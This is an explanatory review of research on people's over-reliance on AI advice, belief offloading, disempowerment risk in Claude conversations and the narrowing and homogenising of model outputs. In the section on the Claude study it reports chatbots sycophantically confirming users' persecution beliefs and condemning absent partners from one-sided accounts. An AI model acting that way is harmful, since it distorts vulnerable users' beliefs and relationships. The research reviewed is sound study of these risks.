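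People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and they followed its advice 79.8% of the time when that advice was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers overall (77%, compared with 65% for people who worked alone). Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

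Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool but goes on thinking. The experiment supports their description of what people did, but it is weaker evidence that people were wrong to do it. With accurate and wrong advice weighted equally, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right, slightly better than working alone. They also had no reason to expect that somebody had told the chatbot to give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational.

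Their third experiment, with 450 people, is more troubling. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, about twice as often as participants without payment or feedback. They still followed it in most cases, even though the feedback gave them evidence that the chatbot was unreliable.

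Each participant also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot. In the group with payment and feedback, participants answered correctly 64.2% of the time on that puzzle, 45.5% of the time when the chatbot was wrong, and 63.3% of the time across all puzzles with the chatbot, so the chatbot did not improve their accuracy overall. Under premise 1 of the argument from hidden training, the test is whether people would respond to signs that a source is unreliable. These participants did, but less than they should have. They had only seven puzzles to learn from, and the experiment can't show whether they would have adjusted further over weeks of use.

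*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to decline a question when they have no good answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and a model called Step 3.5 Flash got nearly all of the questions wrong.

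In the first study, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the fourth and last study, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it might in a search engine, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%. In the second study, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

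Some participants in the second study gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it made sense to answer only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI declined 2% of the time and got 17% right, so many must have lost money. But their average confidence was 73.5, and someone with a 73.5% chance of being right should answer. Their mistake was probably more in believing the AI too much than in choosing to answer given that belief.

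Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the results. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. Someone whose chatbot has usually been right about films could reasonably believe it about a football uniform. The accuracy figures also don't apply to better models. When the team tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others.

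The two sets of experiments show that people readily accept wrong answers from an AI and become more confident as they do. The clearest evidence of over-reliance is that people followed bad advice even when they had feedback. But all the questions had a right answer, so we can learn little from the experiments about questions where the user's own values matter.

### Belief offloading

Belief offloading means taking over a conclusion or value judgement from an AI, acting on it and building it into one's other beliefs. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, give three conditions for it:

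1. **Uptake:** the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI recommended or how it framed the matter.
2. **Commitment:** she reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. **Integration:** the belief lasts and goes on guiding her thoughts and actions in other situations.

Suppose Daniel asks a chatbot for the address of a bicycle shop. He believes the answer because the chatbot gave it, cycles there, and still knows where the shop is a year later. He meets the literal wording of all three conditions, although nobody would worry about him. Guingrich and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the output to be "belief-laden" and saying that simply retrieving information doesn't count as uptake. So belief offloading differs from ordinary cognitive offloading largely in the kind of content involved. Daniel would also find out quickly if the address were wrong.

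Ruth asks a chatbot whether her friend Maya behaved badly by cancelling dinner on Ruth's birthday. It replies that cancelling was inconsiderate and that Ruth deserves friends who respect her. If Ruth remembers that Maya's mother is ill and dismisses the reply, there is no uptake. If she accepts it and sends Maya a cold message but forgets the matter within a week, she meets the first two conditions but not the third. If she comes to see Maya as selfish and takes each of Maya's late replies as further proof, she meets all three. Unlike Daniel, she may never get a clear sign that the answer was wrong, and her coldness may make Maya behave in ways that seem to confirm it.

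The line between the two kinds of question isn't always obvious. In one of Guingrich and colleagues' examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot which grocery shop to use, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. He keeps going there, and he and others come to see him as belonging to a posher set than he would have chosen. That seems a large effect to attribute to one recommendation, but the example shows that asking which shop to use can involve values in a way that asking where a shop is doesn't.

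Guingrich and colleagues first require all three conditions but later say that the first two may be enough, so it is unclear whether Ruth's cold message already counts as belief offloading. They also argue that an AI differs from a human source because it generates and frames a view instead of passing one on. But Ruth's sister could also generate and frame a view over the phone, and Ruth might believe her for no better reason. The paper is purely conceptual, so it can't show how often belief offloading happens.

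### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

Sharma and colleagues looked for related patterns in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They studied what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

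They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't really see things that way. Or she might ask it to write her public comment and submit what it wrote, even though it misstates her position.

Situational disempowerment overlaps with a loss of epistemic autonomy, but it also covers false beliefs that a person has governed well.

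A conversation rarely shows what a person values or does next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. A small Claude model first removed conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The software summarised groups of similar conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual users' chats.

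| Type of potential | Example of a severe case | Severe cases | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot against him | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgements | A user says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

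Signs of distorted actions were slightly more common than severe potential for them because the search for signs in the last column included moderate cases. Mild potential was far more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

These rates depend on how well one AI model can judge another's conversations. On a test set that people had also rated, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. Gross errors were therefore rare there, but "within one level" is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Small error rates also matter a great deal because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, those errors would account for about 750 of the roughly 1,150 severe cases in the sample. The first filter, by contrast, led to undercounting, because it lost slightly more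 than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Sharma and colleagues say that their method can't provide high-precision estimates.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the study that a person's autonomous judgement is "fundamentally compromised" in severe cases. The rating instructions set a lower bar for beliefs, because a conversation also counts as severe if the AI provides fabricated information. A conversation could therefore be rated severe even if the user spotted the fabrication at once and her judgement stayed intact. But outright fabrication was rare in the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. Most often, Claude agreed too readily with something the user already believed.

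Some of these users described ordinary events as evidence that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". In cases involving value judgements, it often judged people's characters, for example calling a user's partner toxic or narcissistic after hearing only the user's account. In cases involving actions, it typically wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users seemed to send unchanged. Ruth's question about Maya belongs to the riskiest area of use, relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% of conversations had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

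### Why potential is not harm

Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to a patient's position with a doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about his illness, so she could easily lead him astray, but most doctors don't. Similarly, a user may ask Claude to write a complete message to her brother, find that it says exactly what she means, and send it. The conversation has potential for distorted action even though her action fits her values.

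Signs of actual disempowerment included users saying that Claude had opened their eyes to a conspiracy, and users regretting a message they had sent. The true rate may be higher, because people who regret following advice don't always return to the chatbot to say so. But these remarks don't confirm disempowerment, because someone who says he confronted his neighbours may be exaggerating, or may have believed in the conspiracy long before he discussed it with Claude.

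Even a low rate can mean many conversations. Sharma and colleagues take a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At 0.076%, the more exact rate for severe potential for distorted beliefs, 76,000 of those conversations would have such potential. That isn't a count of people who lose touch with reality, since one person may have several of these conversations and many will do no harm. Another company's chatbot could also have a quite different rate. The conversations are unlikely to be spread evenly among users. The potential for distorted beliefs was more common when users were in crisis, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it, so a small group of people may have a large share of these conversations.

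To see whether the problem was growing, Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued for months, so the release can't be the whole explanation. Nor can a shift towards personal topics, because the rate also rose within those topics. The data can't distinguish between the other possible explanations. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving feedback. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about simple failures, leaving other kinds of conversation as a larger share of the sample.

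Sharma and colleagues' study also has an obvious conflict of interest, because Anthropic used its own models to study its own product. The company had reasons to prefer low rates, and it controlled the data. Its announcement emphasises that users "are not being passively manipulated" and that they voluntarily give up their judgement. The study partly supports this claim, but the claim also suits the company. On the other hand, few outsiders could have obtained 1.5 million private conversations, and much of what the study found is unflattering. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, included the paper in its 2026 programme. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own chatbots, although outsiders still can't check the original conversations.

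### Choosing to defer

An adult can choose not to spend time wording a difficult message, just as she can pay a lawyer to draft a letter. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not disempowering in itself. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential, perhaps because they got what they wanted. It would be presumptuous to overrule them on the basis of a transcript. A user who asks "What should I say?" may have made the important decision days ago and want help only with the phrasing.

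The users who expressed regret make this defence harder to accept, because they judged the outcome by their own standards. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately. One wrote "it wasn't me", and another wished they had listened to their intuition. Conversations that showed signs of distorted actions or value judgements had below-average ratings. So we can't tell from people's approval at the time whether they were wise to defer.

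Regret doesn't settle the question either. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study doesn't compare the two rates. Someone whose message led to a break-up may be sorry about the break-up, and would not have complained if the same words had worked. "It wasn't me" is more telling than "it went badly" because it concerns whose message it was, not the result.

Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs mostly didn't express regret. They kept believing and rated their conversations above average. If we judged deference by whether users regretted it, theirs would seem reasonable because they hadn't discovered their mistake. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that deferring served them well, especially since many had come to Claude looking for confirmation.

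A better test is whether the person had good reason to think that the AI would judge the matter better than she could. This is how Zagzebski justifies believing on authority. Daniel easily passes the test when he asks for an address. Ruth's chatbot, however, has no information about Maya except what Ruth typed while she was hurt, and a more capable chatbot wouldn't solve that problem. The chatbot may know far more than Ruth does about friendship in general, and could usefully suggest explanations she hasn't considered. But Ruth has known Maya for years, so she is deferring to a source with less evidence than she has about whether Maya is selfish.

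## Digital common sense, and how narrow AI answers are

When the chatbot told Ruth that she deserves friends who respect her, she could see that it was judging Maya. She had less reason to notice the idea of friendship behind the reply, that people should assess their friends and drop those who fall short. Many readers will find this idea obvious. Others would find it strange because they treat an old friend more like a cousin, someone they keep whatever she does. If most chatbots base their advice on this idea, millions of people will meet it repeatedly without hearing an argument for it.

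### Gramsci's common sense

The best-known account of such ideas comes from Antonio Gramsci, who was leading the Italian Communist Party when Mussolini's government imprisoned him in 1926. Around the time of the Seattle strike, he had campaigned for power to pass to the workers' councils in Turin's Fiat factories. In prison he asked why a revolution had succeeded in Russia while similar unrest in Italy had ended in fascism. In Zuckerman's summary, he concluded that capitalism survived partly through ownership and force, and partly because schools, newspapers and the church taught people that inequality was how things should be. Gramsci called this cultural dominance hegemony.

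Common sense, as he uses the term, is a worldview that passes for the way things are. A Turin worker who felt that striking was disloyal to his employer might never have heard anyone argue the point. Murru and Selva (2025), in *Senso comune artificiale*, point out that Italian has two terms for what English calls "common sense". *Senso comune* is the stock of things that everybody knows, much of it banal. *Buon senso* is the good judgement to take from that stock what helps in a given situation. English uses one term for both, so an assumption can sound wise merely because it is widespread.

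Computer scientists use "common sense" to mean everyday knowledge that people rarely bother to state, such as that a dropped glass may break. A project called Cyc spent decades entering such facts by hand, and researchers now test language models on similar facts. It is harmless for chatbots to agree about glass. But these tests reward whatever most people supposedly know, and some of that differs between countries, such as what guests bring to a wedding. The tests can therefore also reward conformity to one culture.

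Expert consensus differs from Gramsci's common sense because experts can give their reasons. Climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and they can say what findings would change their minds. A user who picks up the same belief from a chatbot and never thinks about it holds it as common sense, even though the belief is just as true. Propaganda differs from common sense because someone is trying to spread it, as with the instruction that made Grok bring up "white genocide". Common sense can spread without anyone intending it, though it may start as propaganda whose source people have forgotten.

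### A definition for AI

"Digital common sense" has no settled definition. The closest concept in the literature is Murru and Selva's "artificial common sense", a generic stock of familiar, plausible-sounding things to say, which a model adapts to the person asking. They argue that it is generic because AI text follows recognisable genres, companies want one product to suit many kinds of customer, and a model imitates what any ordinary person might say.

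Murru and Selva asked ChatGPT and Claude about surrogacy while posing as left- and right-leaning users of different genders. The answers kept using the same legal, ethical and socio-economic frames, but within those frames they varied with the user's profile in ways that reinforced stereotypes. A left-wing woman and a right-wing man could therefore get different answers without either seeing a view from outside the frames. The study was qualitative and covered one topic and two models, both now old, so it shows what digital common sense could look like but not how widespread it is.

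Zuckerman is more concerned with where the assumptions come from and how far they spread. He argues that models from different companies share them because the models were trained on much the same writing. The two accounts can be combined to define digital common sense as the assumptions that AI answers present as obvious and that users may come to share without examining them. This definition includes true assumptions, but it excludes any view that an answer openly argues for, however biased, because the user can see that the view is open to dispute.

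A chatbot's even-handedness can be part of digital common sense too. In *From conflict to concealment*, Hejazi, Franch and colleagues argue that models smooth over conflict and present a harmonious "universal culture" in which a fragment of human culture stands for the whole. A calm summary of both sides in Seattle would fit this description, since it suggests that they could have settled the matter by discussing it. But the evidence comes from a few case studies. Targeted prompts also easily brought the hidden biases back, so the conflict seems to be missing only from the models' default answers.

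### Zuckerman's argument, and agreement on facts

Zuckerman's lecture applies Gramsci to AI in roughly five steps:

1. The large models all learned from subsets of the same body of digitised text.
2. The people who wrote it come disproportionately from rich Western countries.
3. The models absorb these writers' values, and even a determined owner finds them hard to remove.
4. As people turn to AI for information, the values reach them as ordinary answers.
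5. AI therefore automates the work that schools, newspapers and churches did in Gramsci's account, which was to keep renewing a dominant culture.

The second step has good support. Nine of the ten largest Wikipedias are in European languages. The tenth is in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and a Swedish user generated most of it with a program. Indonesian has about 200 million speakers but too little online text to contribute much to a language model.

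Zuckerman adds that gaps in a model's knowledge are rarely visible in its answers. A Kashmiri colleague of his asks ChatGPT to write story openings, and it does well when the story is about a young man in London or Paris. When the story is set in Srinagar, the largest city in Kashmir, it supplies generic details of a poor country that would fool an American but not a Kashmiri. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates why such gaps are hardest to notice for the readers who most need to be told about them.

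The comparison with Gramsci is less convincing on whose interests the shared values serve. The hegemony Gramsci described protected factory owners. The writers who shaped today's models include bloggers, academics and Wikipedia's volunteers, and the training text that Ceron and colleagues sampled leaned left. A model whose answers favored the Seattle strikers would be unlikely to serve capitalist interests. Zuckerman acknowledges that the models' values are closer to his own than to Elon Musk's, but he is troubled by any one group's outlook becoming so hard to dislodge.

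A more general objection is that models often agree because they are right. The five models in *How Woke is Grok?* agreed that the earth is very old, as five well-informed people would, and disagreement on that question would not be a useful kind of diversity. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, also say that well-trained models should answer factual questions alike.

This objection explains much of the agreement that worries Zuckerman, but not agreement about values or about which of many true facts to include in an answer. Models can also agree on a mistake, as when the ones Mohamed Atari tested described the "average human" as someone from a rich Western country. A fair test of Zuckerman's argument therefore needs questions to which well-informed people would give different answers.

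### Why models narrow

A skewed collection of text would limit a model's answers even if the model reproduced the text perfectly. If few people write online in Kashmiri, a perfect copy of the internet will contain little about Srinagar. The way models generate text can narrow their answers further. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how closely its choices follow those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks each word with the probability it assigned. At lower temperatures it picks the most likely words more often than that, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Many systems also discard the least likely words.

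Post-training on ratings tends to push in the same direction. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters favour answers that the model already found likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct, and collecting more ratings does not remove this preference. Developers usually reward the model for answers that raters like but penalise it for moving far from its starting point, so popularity counts twice, through the ratings and through the original probabilities. In the simplest case, if the original model and the raters each favour the same view by two to one, the trained model favours it by four to one.

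*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which a model discards minority opinions completely, and reports that it occurred in experiments with two small models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which models kept their variety when they learned from worked examples but lost it when they learned from preferences. After the preference training, all of a model's answers to a question meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA. But TruthfulQA is about common misconceptions, and many of its questions have one right answer, so some of that narrowing may be an improvement.

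Narrowing isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' answers varied more than the material they were supposed to match, and that further training on examples could correct both too little variety and too much.

These causes could make each model repetitive without making different models resemble one another. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the resemblance to what developers have in common. They draw on the same large collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl, all train models to predict the next word, and use overlapping post-training methods. Models may also learn from text that other models wrote. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each factor contributes.

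### How a minority view can almost disappear

Suppose 60% of people think the Seattle strike was justified, 30% think it was wrong, and 10% think the strikers should have gone further and taken over the city. A model learns these shares exactly, and each of its answers presents one view. If it gave each view as often as people hold it, 100 of every 1,000 people who asked would be told that the strikers should have taken over the city.

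Now suppose the model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The squares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each square by 0.46 gives about 78%, 20% and 2%, so only about 22 people in 1,000 would get the third view.

| View of the strike | People | Squared | Cubed | Least likely 10% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | 60% | 78% | 89% | 67% |
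| Wrong | 30% | 20% | 11% | 33% |
| Should have gone further | 10% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities for a single choice of word. In the simplest case, post-training also squares them if the raters divide in the same proportions as the text. Giving the ratings twice as much weight would cube the probabilities. Real models choose many words in a row and learn from raters who don't mirror the public, so the exact figures are illustrative.

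The loss can be expressed using the "effective number" of views, which is the number of equally common views that would produce the same variety. This number is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each view's share, and it falls from 2.5 for the original shares to 1.8 after squaring. Even someone who asks ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing the third view under the original shares, and an 80% chance after squaring.

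An answer that describes all three views would avoid the problem, whatever their probabilities. Models can often do this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models are better at describing a spread of opinion than at reproducing it across many separate answers. But a model can list the views on a strike only because the question is plainly open to dispute. An assumption that seems too obvious to mention, such as the idea of friendship in Ruth's advice, is unlikely to appear in a list of alternatives.

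### Chatbots compared with web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, compares the range of AI answers with that of the web. The researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests, such as one for an essay, about each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. A language model then broke the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million separate claims. After grouping claims that meant the same thing, the researchers calculated the effective number of claims with the formula used above for views of the strike. They did the same for up to 40 of Google's top results on each topic.

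On average, the web pages had an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reports that GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the difference is about 16% as a percentage of Google's figure. The real gap could be larger, because the researchers equalised how thoroughly they sampled each model but usually had a less complete sample of the web.

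The gap describes what a large population would encounter, not what one person loses, since hardly anyone words a question about K-pop in 200 ways or reads 40 web pages about it. The method also counts claims without checking whether they are true. Some of the web's advantage may therefore be mistakes, because a page that gives the wrong date for the fall of the Berlin Wall adds to the web's variety.

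Variety increased across model generations in every family the researchers tested except Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains, but the study doesn't cover GPT-5's successors. Letting models draw on retrieved web pages raised the effective number of claims by about 657 from an average of 940. Variety fell as model size increased, from small to medium to large, perhaps because larger models memorise more. A company that moves its users to a larger and more capable model could therefore narrow what they read, unless it also improves retrieval.

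Wright and colleagues also found evidence for the cultural skew that Zuckerman describes. For eight countries, they compared the models' claims about local people and events with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The English version was significantly better represented in the claims for five countries, and the local version for none. The researchers asked their questions in English, which probably gave English sources some advantage. Even so, an English speaker who asks about another country's history will tend to get the account that circulates in English.

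Retrieval did not remove this inequality. It added more variety for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those from other countries. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, which may explain part of the difference. The models' answers about a country gained more variety when the search returned more varied pages about it.

### Models compared with people

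Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The tasks were to think of unusual uses for common objects, such as a fork or a hammer, to build a chain of up to 20 associations from a starting word, and to list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The main comparison used only seven of the models, each from a different developer, so that several versions of one model would not exaggerate the similarity among models.

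Software converted each set of responses into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured the distance between every pair of sets. A distance of 0 means two sets have the same meaning, and larger distances mean they differ more.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
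| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, although individually they were about as original. In the test on uses for an object, the models scored 0.711 for originality and the people 0.696. So a user who gets a clever suggestion for using a hammer can't tell from it that other users are getting much the same one. Choosing another provider may not help much, since five versions of Meta's Llama were about as different from one another as models from unrelated companies were.

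Shared phrasing probably accounts for some of the similarity. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, the gap between people and models halved, from 0.28 to 0.14. Changing the instructions also narrowed the gap. A system prompt asking for imaginative answers raised the average distance between models from 0.459 to 0.503, and a more insistent one that promised $200 for the highest score raised it to 0.576. Even a prompt asking for bland and soulless answers raised it to 0.492, so part of the improvement may come from giving the models any unusual instruction. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and tests about forks and hammers don't show how models handle politics or history.

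### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions that people had asked a chatbot, all with no single right answer, and collected 50 answers to each question from each of 25 models. The researchers scored similarity on a scale where 1 means two answers have the same meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". In metaphors about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

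But any two answers to the same question will be fairly similar, since they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated questions as a reference, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, though they say this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers that express different ideas in reply to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggested.

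Neither team could say whether people would do better. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human volunteers might well do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers, but suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

They also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a sculptor in 18.4%, and some answers included several images. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, the effective number of images was 1.86, about the same as for the views of the strike after squaring. However, time was an unusually favourable example for the original study because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

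Rewording the request made the answers more varied on most of the paper's measures. When the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety more than tripled. Among the answers that could be classified, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so much of the new variety may be in the wording rather than the ideas.

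*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another technique, which is to ask the model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability, and then pick one at random according to those probabilities. This uses models' ability to describe a range of answers that they seldom produce when asked for one at a time. It suits someone who knows they want an unusual metaphor. But Ruth was asking about a cancelled dinner, and had no reason to ask for several ideas of what friendship is.

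## Whether people come to think alike, and when that is harmful

Chatbots can give a narrow range of answers without making their readers think alike. People converge only if many of them use similar models, adopt what they read, and keep believing it after the session ends. In the Seattle strike example, people held the three views in shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, while the model presented them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. Suppose a third of people ask the model each year, and one in five of those adopts whichever view it gives. After one year, the share who think the strikers should have gone further falls from 10% to about 9.5%. If the changes last and the same thing happens every year, the share is about 6% after ten years. If everyone returns to their old opinion within the year, it never falls below about 9.5%.

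Those rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. There is good evidence that people use similar models. The evidence is mixed on whether they adopt more than the models' wording, and there is very little evidence on how long any effect lasts.

### What people write and think up with AI

ChatGPT alone has a vast audience. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that practical guidance and writing make up more than half of the messages people send to it. Most of these requests have no single right answer. Wenger and Kenett found that other companies' models tend to give similar answers.

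*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, March 2026) makes the best-known case that people are converging too. It is an opinion paper that reviews more than a hundred works on language, perspective and reasoning. It reports no new data, and it selects its evidence to support an argument. Much of that evidence is also about models, not people. In one study it cites, GPT-4o took four times as long to learn to classify vehicles when it reasoned step by step, because it kept applying a simple rule to the exceptions. That is a reason to worry about how models reason, but it doesn't show that their users reason the same way.

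The evidence on language is more relevant. When language models polish people's Reddit posts, news articles and essays, the texts become more alike in complexity, and the writer's politics, personality, gender and age become harder to predict from them. For example, people who are open to new experience tend to use more long words, and polishing weakens that link. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a preprint of this work, also reports that style is growing more uniform outside experiments, on Reddit and in scientific writing.

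But the person who had her essay polished is as open to experience as she was before, though her readers can now tell less about her. This can be welcome because it makes it harder for an employer or a government to profile people from their writing. It can also hide important information. Sourati and colleagues point out that people at risk of Alzheimer's disease show early signs in their writing, such as repetition and missing function words, which an AI assistant would remove.

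Ideas are a better test of whether people think alike than polish is. Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment on short stories has become the standard reference. A later revision of *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) summarises it as showing that help from AI could make stories more creative but also made them considerably more similar to one another. Sourati and colleagues describe the same pattern in experiments on generating ideas. People with ChatGPT had more ideas, in more detail, and the less experienced writers gained most, but different people's ideas were closer in meaning. No single writer has a reason to avoid this, because her own story is better and she never sees the others that resemble it.

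The effect on ideas may not extend to work in which people have a reason to differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared programs submitted to data-analysis contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers often need an arbitrary number to start a random process, and more and more of them chose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. AI assistants seem to have reinforced this habit. The literal code of submissions to the same contest also became more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems did.

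His study covers seven years of real work, which makes it a useful check on short experiments. It relies on software to detect whether two programs take the same approach, and that software could miss a gradual convergence. Contestants also want to beat each other, which gives them a motive to look for methods their rivals haven't tried, and someone asking for advice about a friend doesn't have that motive.

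Researchers studying opinions have mostly measured shifts in the average rather than changes in variety. In the autocomplete experiments, people moved towards the assistant's side, and readers of GPT-4o's default history of Seattle moved slightly to the left. But if every reader moves a tenth of a point to the left, they disagree with each other exactly as much as before. Opinions converge only if people who start far from the AI's position move further towards it than people who start near it. That seems likely when everyone hears the same answer, but to show it, an experiment has to compare the spread of opinion as well as the average.

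People also differ in how much AI text they adopt. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research finding that students who had enjoyed writing before AI tended to add their own thinking to its output, while those who had struggled were more likely to adopt its text wholesale. If that holds more widely, AI would increase the similarity among weak writers more than among strong ones.

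### How long the effect lasts

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) is one of the few experiments that continued to test people after they stopped using the AI. Sixty-one college students worked on creative tasks over seven days, some with ChatGPT and some without, and completed a follow-up 30 days later. ChatGPT raised its users' creativity during the five days they had it. Without it, on the seventh day and at the follow-up, their creativity was back where it had started, but their ideas remained more alike than the other group's.

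Critics of AI most fear this pattern, in which the uniformity outlasts the benefit. But the experiment had only 61 students in two groups, so a few who happened to remember the same suggestions could account for much of the result. It also used the version of ChatGPT available at the time and tested creative tasks, so it can't show whether opinions would follow the same pattern. It needs repeating with more people and newer models.

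Speech can also offer clues about whether people are coming to think alike, since they usually talk without an assistant. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites studies which found that words typical of language models have spread in academic writing and podcasts. But some podcasters read from scripts, and people can pick up a word without adopting a view. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also say that the spread of these words is not the same as people handing over decisions.

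The reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted two months, so a conversation with an AI can have a lasting effect on a belief. This doesn't show that people with different views grow permanently more alike. Sourati and colleagues list the long-term effects of relying on AI among their open questions and say the field lacks studies that follow people over time.

### When AI-shaped text trains the next model

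The effects could grow even if each one is small, because companies train new models on text that people wrote with the help of old ones. Suppose a second model learns only from the answers of the model that squared the shares of the three views, and then squares the shares again. The shares would then be about 94%, 6% and 0.07%. Of 10,000 people who ask the second model, about seven would read that the strikers should have gone further, compared with 1,000 if it gave each view as often as people originally held it.

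The result depends heavily on two assumptions, that the second model sees no other text and that it sharpens the shares again.

| What the second model does | Justified | Wrong | Should have gone further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns only from the first model's answers and squares | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Learns half from those answers and half from people's original views, and squares | 88% | 11% | 0.7% |
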